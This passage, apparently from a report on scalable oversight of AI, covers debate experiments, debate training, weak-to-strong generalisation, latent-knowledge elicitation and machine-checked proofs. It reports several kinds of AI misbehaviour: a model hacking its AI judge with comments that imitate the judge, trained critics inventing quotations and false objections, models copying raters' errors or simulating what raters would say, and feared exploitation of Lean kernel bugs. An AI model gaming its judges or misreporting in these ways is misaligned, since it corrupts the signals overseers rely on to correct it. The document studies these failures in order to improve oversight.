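| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The AI judges had little to gain from debate because they already knew most of the answers, so the results don't establish the basic difference between people and AI that the paper's title suggests. When prompts gave half the judges a wrong belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but barely changed that of most other models. The judges in that test had instructions both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so their results may partly reflect how each model handled the conflict.

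Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model could agree or disagree with it. This setup avoids making an AI defend an answer it would otherwise reject, which can make consultancy look worse than it is. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdict by running a program or comparing the solution with the answer key.

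In three of the five pairs of debater and judge tested, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In these three pairs, the rate at which the judge accepted incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as with consultancy. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

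Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two critic-judge pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions with little effort before relying on a debate. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so without further training a single critique did nearly as well as a full debate.

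Instead of having two AIs debate, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had them work together to find the point on which their disagreement depended, and let each adopt the other's answer. On very hard science and general knowledge questions, weaker AI judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with ordinary debate.

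That gain depends on the AIs being honest. When they agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the judge's accuracy depends mainly on theirs. Jiang and colleagues assume the AIs follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge a dishonest model could defeat either method.

### Training a model through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of these experiments used models without further training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human ratings with verdicts from an AI. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the true answers but used them only to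 measure results, except in one comparison run.

In ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote a solution and earned more reward when the judge accepted it more often. In the debate version, a copy of the model also criticized each solution, and the judge read both the solution and the criticism. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The solver and critic trained together while the judge stayed fixed.

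Without a critic, the model learnt to hack the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included comments written to look like the judge's. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With debate, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

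| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. It raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

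The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words on the critic's statements prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy but also taught critics to win with false objections.

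Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and often fooled the judge. Letting the solver reply to the criticism made the judge more accurate, and the trained model did nearly as well as it had with the stronger judge. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because critics are less likely to bluff when they haven't been trained to win.

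Another test is evidence against the idea that truth has a natural advantage. The researchers trained a critic on true answers, rewarding it when it convinced the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. When it only had to say whether solutions were correct, it learnt to do so accurately, so it could recognise errors much better than it could convince the judge of them.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as before. This is only mildly encouraging, because a model that had learnt to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only instructed to.

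No people took part, and mathematics problems have definite answers, so they leave less room for persuasion than most of what human raters judge. The judge could also solve about two thirds of the problems itself, whereas a person judging superhuman outputs might not be able to solve any of the problems involved.

### As the gap in ability grows

A method that works with a slightly weaker judge may fail with a much weaker one. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in four games between AI models, including debate and a search for malicious code, and rated the models' ability on the Elo scale used in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded most often at a fixed gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

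Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps in strength between models make each step more reliable but require more steps, so errors have more chances to build up, as they do when people split a question into parts.

Debate may work best when the judge is only moderately weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which debate could lower an AI judge's accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when it was the same model. The human judges don't clearly fit this pattern, since they presumably had the largest knowledge gap with the debaters and still improved. None of these experiments varied the gap between human judges and AI debaters, so they don't show how that gap affects accuracy, which is what a developer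 would most need to know.

### Questioning a single model

Ordinary users usually deal with only one AI, so nobody argues the other side. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes when a person can rely on questioning that AI. The person picks small checks and the AI supplies the details. Only passed checks count as evidence, however good the AI's explanation sounds. The person accepts the AI's claim after enough passed checks and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

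For this to work, each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers) correctly. A quick random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five such tests at most about 3% of the time. If the person carries out each test correctly 98% of the time, a correct product passes all five about 90% of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand might take so many steps that the person would almost certainly make a mistake.

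The method works less well when a false claim has only one flaw. Suppose a conference schedule violates one of its 20 requirements. Checking one requirement at random finds the violation only 5% of the time. Bringing the chance of missing it below 5% would take 59 such checks, and if each check is 98% reliable, a sound schedule would pass all 59 only 30% of the time. It would be better for the person to check all 20 requirements once. A debate could be even quicker, because an honest opponent who knew about the violation could point straight to it.

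These guarantees cover only claims that are definitely true or false, and someone has to establish how reliable each check is. That is straightforward for a schedule but not for advice on whether to build a flood barrier. When the researchers ran simulations with an AI playing the person, answers that survived questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

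### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving has kept working on these problems, first at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute and now as chief scientist of Resolution, a new research nonprofit. In August 2026 he discussed them for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is far more pessimistic about controlling superhuman AI. They began by listing beliefs on which they might differ. Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superhuman AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

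Irving does not seem to think current methods will simply carry over to more capable models. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said he expected a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, good results with today's debaters are only weak evidence about how debate will work after that shift.

Yudkowsky's claim is also about institutions, so a successful debate experiment could not refute it by itself. Companies would also have to use the method even when it slowed them down. In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate training took longer to reach its peak than ordinary RLAIF and was harder to run. But its accuracy was 2 points higher, and it protected against a problem that a company without an answer key might not have noticed.

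## Training and checking without a direct verdict from raters

A debate still needs someone to judge who won, and that person may be wrong. Developers would rather not ask people for verdicts on the hardest outputs. They can train a model on labels that are less accurate or come from easier tasks, and hope it performs better than whoever supplied them. They can also use knowledge already in the model, or check its outputs by computer or against eventual outcomes. People still have a role in each of these methods, but their task is often easier.

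### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A capable model may already understand a task better than the person who labels its training examples. The labels then only have to show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small AI model in place of the human rater:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes.
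2. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it can do the task.

If the student does better than its supervisor, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student - weak supervisor)/(strong ceiling - weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score from step 3. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%. The student has then recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would score 60% and recover 0%.

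The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% for the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels up a chain of ever larger models |
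| Predicting raters' preferences for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, though a large gap remained |

The bottom row, which is closest to what human raters do, shows the worst result. In the example above, recovering 10% of the gap would lift the student from 60% to only 63%. The "correct" labels in that row were people's own preferences, so the experiment did not test whether a student could judge better than people.

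On the language tasks, the confidence method raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. It encourages the student to keep its own answer when the label disagrees, which helps if the student is usually right in such cases. If the student has a misconception, the method would presumably strengthen that too.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current students would recover. The students also had the advantage of being trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well. No such text exists for tasks beyond human ability, which superhuman models will have to be overseen on. Without correct labels, a developer also can't calculate the gap recovered.

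### Mistakes that a student can copy

How well a student model recovers the true verdicts depends on the kind of mistakes in its labels. Suppose raters mislabel 2,000 of 10,000 outputs. If the mistakes are random, a student that learns to give the true verdict will match 80% of the labels, and no other rule will predict new labels better, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

Suppose the 2,000 mistakes are all on answers with invented citations, which the raters always label as good. Judging every answer correctly would still match 80% of the labels, but predicting what a rater would say would match all of them. Training rewards the student for matching labels, so a student that can predict the raters' mistakes will learn to reproduce them. Collecting more labels only makes it easier for the student to learn to predict the raters.

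Burns and colleagues saw signs of such copying. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all its training examples once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This may not carry over to human supervisors. A large model has probably not learnt how a small model goes wrong, but it was trained on billions of words written by people and may easily imitate their mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as one way their experiment may be too easy.

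Later theory mostly confirms that the supervisor limits the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error, and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated and that the student must not train for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This would be useful because a developer can measure disagreement without knowing which is right. But a student can also disagree because it is wrong, which the assumptions have to rule out.

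*Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for filtering out bad labels before training. A small network uses the weak supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct, and the student model trains only on labels that pass. The student can then supervise a larger model, and the gains add up along the chain. Nobody can read a human rater's internal activity in this way. A developer would have to rely on substitutes such as stated confidence or time spent, which fail to catch wrong labels that a rater gives quickly and confidently.

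The same paper notes that a supervisor's labels may leave out something the supervisor has no way to represent, a problem that filtering can't solve. For example, a lay rater's verdicts on virology answers may be correct about what they cover but contain nothing about the details that matter to a virologist.

### Reliable labels on easier problems

A developer can collect labels on easy problems when people would label hard ones poorly. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains an evaluator on problems that people can judge reliably, using labels for each step of a solution or for the final answer. The evaluator then scores answers to harder problems, which people never judge. Its scores are used either to pick the best of several answers or as the reward for further training.

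The method assumes that the ability to evaluate solutions carries over to harder tasks better than the ability to find them. This seems plausible in mathematics, where the same rules determine whether a step is valid in a school exercise and in a research paper. It is less plausible for research plans, because a good large project depends on choosing the right question, while a good small one may need little more than care. An evaluator that had seen only small projects would have had no chance to learn how to judge that choice.

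Its scores on hard problems are also extrapolations, so the developer needs some hard problems with known answers to test them. People also have to decide which problems are easy. A rater who is confidently wrong about a problem will put it in the easy set with the wrong label.

### Getting at what a model already knows

A model may contain information showing that an answer is wrong even when no rater knows it is. In 2022 Paul Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge".

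Suppose an AI designs changes to a power grid and can predict what would follow, including a fault that the control room's instruments wouldn't show. Raters want it to answer truthfully when they ask whether the grid will be safe, so they train it on cases where they think they know the answer. The AI could learn to report either what it predicts will happen or what a rater who looked at the instruments would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call a model that does the latter a human simulator.

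A rule that reports what the model believes and a rule that simulates the raters give the same answer whenever the raters are right, so labels from those cases can't separate them. The rules differ when the instruments would fool the raters, but there the raters' labels match the simulating rule's answers. Collecting more labels of the same kind therefore doesn't help. Eliciting the model's knowledge would stop it from repeating human errors that it could have corrected, but this solves only part of the problem, because a model that reports exactly what it believes can still be mistaken.

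### Labels that fit together

One response is to do without the raters' labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples by searching for a set of labels that fit together. Their method gives each possible set a score:

score = α × predictability - contradictions

To get the predictability, the model reads all the labelled examples except one and estimates the probability of the remaining label. The method repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The weight α usually starts at 50. The search works as follows:

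1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the rest.
3. Fix any contradictions this causes.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, usually undo the change, and do so more strictly as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label so that early mistakes can change.

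The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had found. The table shows the accuracy of the trained Llama 3.1 models.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on people's labels | Trained on coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
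| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The blog task is the best evidence about superhuman judgement. Five people who tried it were right only about 60% of the time, and the correct answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves, not from raters. The result for helpful answers is weaker evidence because the test labels were the majority views of four people. The trained model predicted these majority views better than a model trained on single votes, but that doesn't show that it judged helpfulness better than people do.

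In another test, models learned more from coherent labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. This is an exception to the rule that random errors do less harm than systematic ones. The model would probably have made the mistakes in the coherent labels anyway, so training on them adds few new errors. A rater's systematic mistakes, however, can teach the model errors it would not have made on its own.

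Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. An AI reward model scored them both, so any mistake it shared with the assistant trained without human labels would have gone unnoticed.

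### When coherence finds the wrong concept

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its answers matched this preference no more often than chance. The model already has a standard for good poems, and labels based on that standard are consistent with one another. The researchers could see the failure because they knew the right answers. A developer who wanted the model to apply an unusual standard of harm, and had no labels to test with, might not notice that it had applied a common one.

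An earlier method, CCS, searched a model's internal activity for a pattern that behaved like truth, using logical consistency alone. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected that many other features of a text are just as consistent. Wen and colleagues added predictability to answer this objection. On questions about common misconceptions, their method scored 90.9% against 63% for CCS. This test matters because popular errors are also coherent, in that someone who believes one may well believe others. For the model, truth was evidently a more natural reading of the task than popular error.

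It isn't clear that a model would learn to give true answers to questions that no person can answer. A model that simulated what people would say would also give coherent answers, since they would all follow from what people believe. Internet text includes many corrections of popular misconceptions, but it can't correct mistakes that nobody has noticed.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence often works. A model's original training on text teaches it which sets of answers are plausible together, and preferring such sets protects against fitting noise. The paper therefore calls the full process semi-supervised. The last stage uses no labels, but the original training text contains the judgement of the people who wrote it. The paper shows that such a model is the best available starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answers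 are true.

People also have to write a description of what they want, such as "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Wen and colleagues say that people must then check whether the model interprets the description as intended, and suggest that critiques and other assistance could help. Raters would still have to judge difficult outputs during this check, though perhaps far fewer.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

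In some fields a computer can judge outputs instead of human raters. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, one reading would take about ten years of full-time work.

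Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. One independently written program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result on 21 November after answering four questions (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

| Question | How people answered it |
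|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in number theory and Lean had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the two |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checking programs, in different programming languages, accepted it |

Only the top row requires someone to understand the mathematics, and they need to understand only the statement. A careless rater could go wrong here. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The false version allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so the equation holds when all three are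 0.

People wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before the proof existed, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Claude could not choose an easier statement. Other results need more caution. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

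The statement of a theorem can also be too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. A person who reviews them does much the same work as any other rater and can miss things for the same reasons.

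### Checking the checker

People also need to trust the program that checks the proof. Lean relies on a small core program called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel during 2026, and some people worried that an AI would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The formal proof assumes standard set theory, so people still have to trust that assumption, but this requires far less trust than a stranger's 250,000 pages would.

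A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software that the program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a compression program that had such a proof. The tests exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

None of these checks shows why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a version of only 76,000 lines, which appeared on 25 November, also passed his computer checks. He is also writing a guide for human readers with help from AI models. Its 22 November draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A developer who wanted to reward proofs for being illuminating as well as correct would still need mathematicians to read them.

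### What a software proof guarantees

The gap between a formal statement and what people want is usually wider for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The proofs build on fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a fuzz test tries.

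EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that each of 239 test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The guarantee applies to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. It doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

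A calendar library that turned every date into 1 January could satisfy this guarantee if none of the tests compared dates, but its users would consider it broken. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, because the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. Automated tools seldom find them, since nothing crashes and often nobody has written the rule down.

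Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification, the formal description of what a program should do. They work for a company that verifies software, so they have an interest in this work being valuable, but the argument is sound. A proof can only show that the program meets the specification, so somebody who knows what the users need has to read the specification itself. This is a better task for a rater than reading the code, because a specification can be much shorter. A rater can still overlook a missing requirement, just as someone writing a rubric can.

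### Work that has no checker

A computer can't approve an essay in this way, because nobody can write a specification that every good essay meets and every bad one fails. A program can check the length, the spelling and whether each quotation appears in its source, but a dull or unfair essay could pass all these tests. To check for fairness, the program would need a definition it could apply, but people who agree that an essay is unfair often can't say exactly what rule it breaks.

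Policy advice is harder to check because it includes claims about the future. A program could prove that a flood barrier keeps a town dry in a model of the river, but not that the model is accurate. The town would also have to decide how much money flood protection is worth, and reasonable people differ on that. A research strategy is even harder to check, because its value depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

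Partial checks are still worthwhile. If a program verifies the arithmetic and the quotations in a policy report, raters can spend their time on the argument. But a model trained only on such checks, or only on claim-by-claim ratings, may neglect the argument. Wen and colleagues note that verifiable rewards are unavailable for most tasks, which is why they looked for another source of labels.

### Waiting for the outcome

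When no checker exists, a developer can sometimes act on an output and see what happens. The researchers who each spent over 100 hours carrying out project ideas did this, and the results changed the ranking that reviewers had given the ideas. Testing outputs this way takes too much work to replace ratings, but testing a small number can show how far to trust the ratings. A developer might carry out 20 of 1,000 highly rated proposals, chosen at random. If 12 succeed, the success rate for all 1,000 is probably between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that raters were wrong if they expected nearly all the proposals to work.

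The sample should also include proposals that raters rejected. If a developer tries only the proposals that raters approve, it can discover that an approved proposal was bad but not that a rejected one was good. Raters could then dismiss every strange but brilliant idea and still look reliable.

Luck makes single outcomes weak evidence. Suppose good policy advice works out 60% of the time and bad advice 40%. A developer who starts out thinking an AI adviser is equally likely to be good or bad should be only 60% confident that it is good after one success. The developer would reach 95% only once successes outnumbered failures by eight, which would take a good adviser about 40 cases on average. If each case took two years and the developer tried them one after another, reaching 95% would take about 80 years on average.

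Advisers can give earlier evidence of their judgement by making dated predictions. An AI that recommends a flood barrier could also predict the price of steel next spring, the contractors' bids and the river's height after the next heavy rain. Accurate predictions would be evidence that it judges the river and the costs well, but not necessarily that it is right about whether to build. They would be weaker evidence if the AI chose what to predict, because it could pick easy questions.

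Outcomes are least useful for checking outputs that could cause extreme harm. Nobody should build a pathogen to test whether its design works, and a developer can't wait for a rare disaster to learn that raters should have rejected a plan. Even for an ordinary project, someone has to decide what counts as success and when to measure it. A flood barrier may look like a waste of money for 30 years before it saves a town from a flood.
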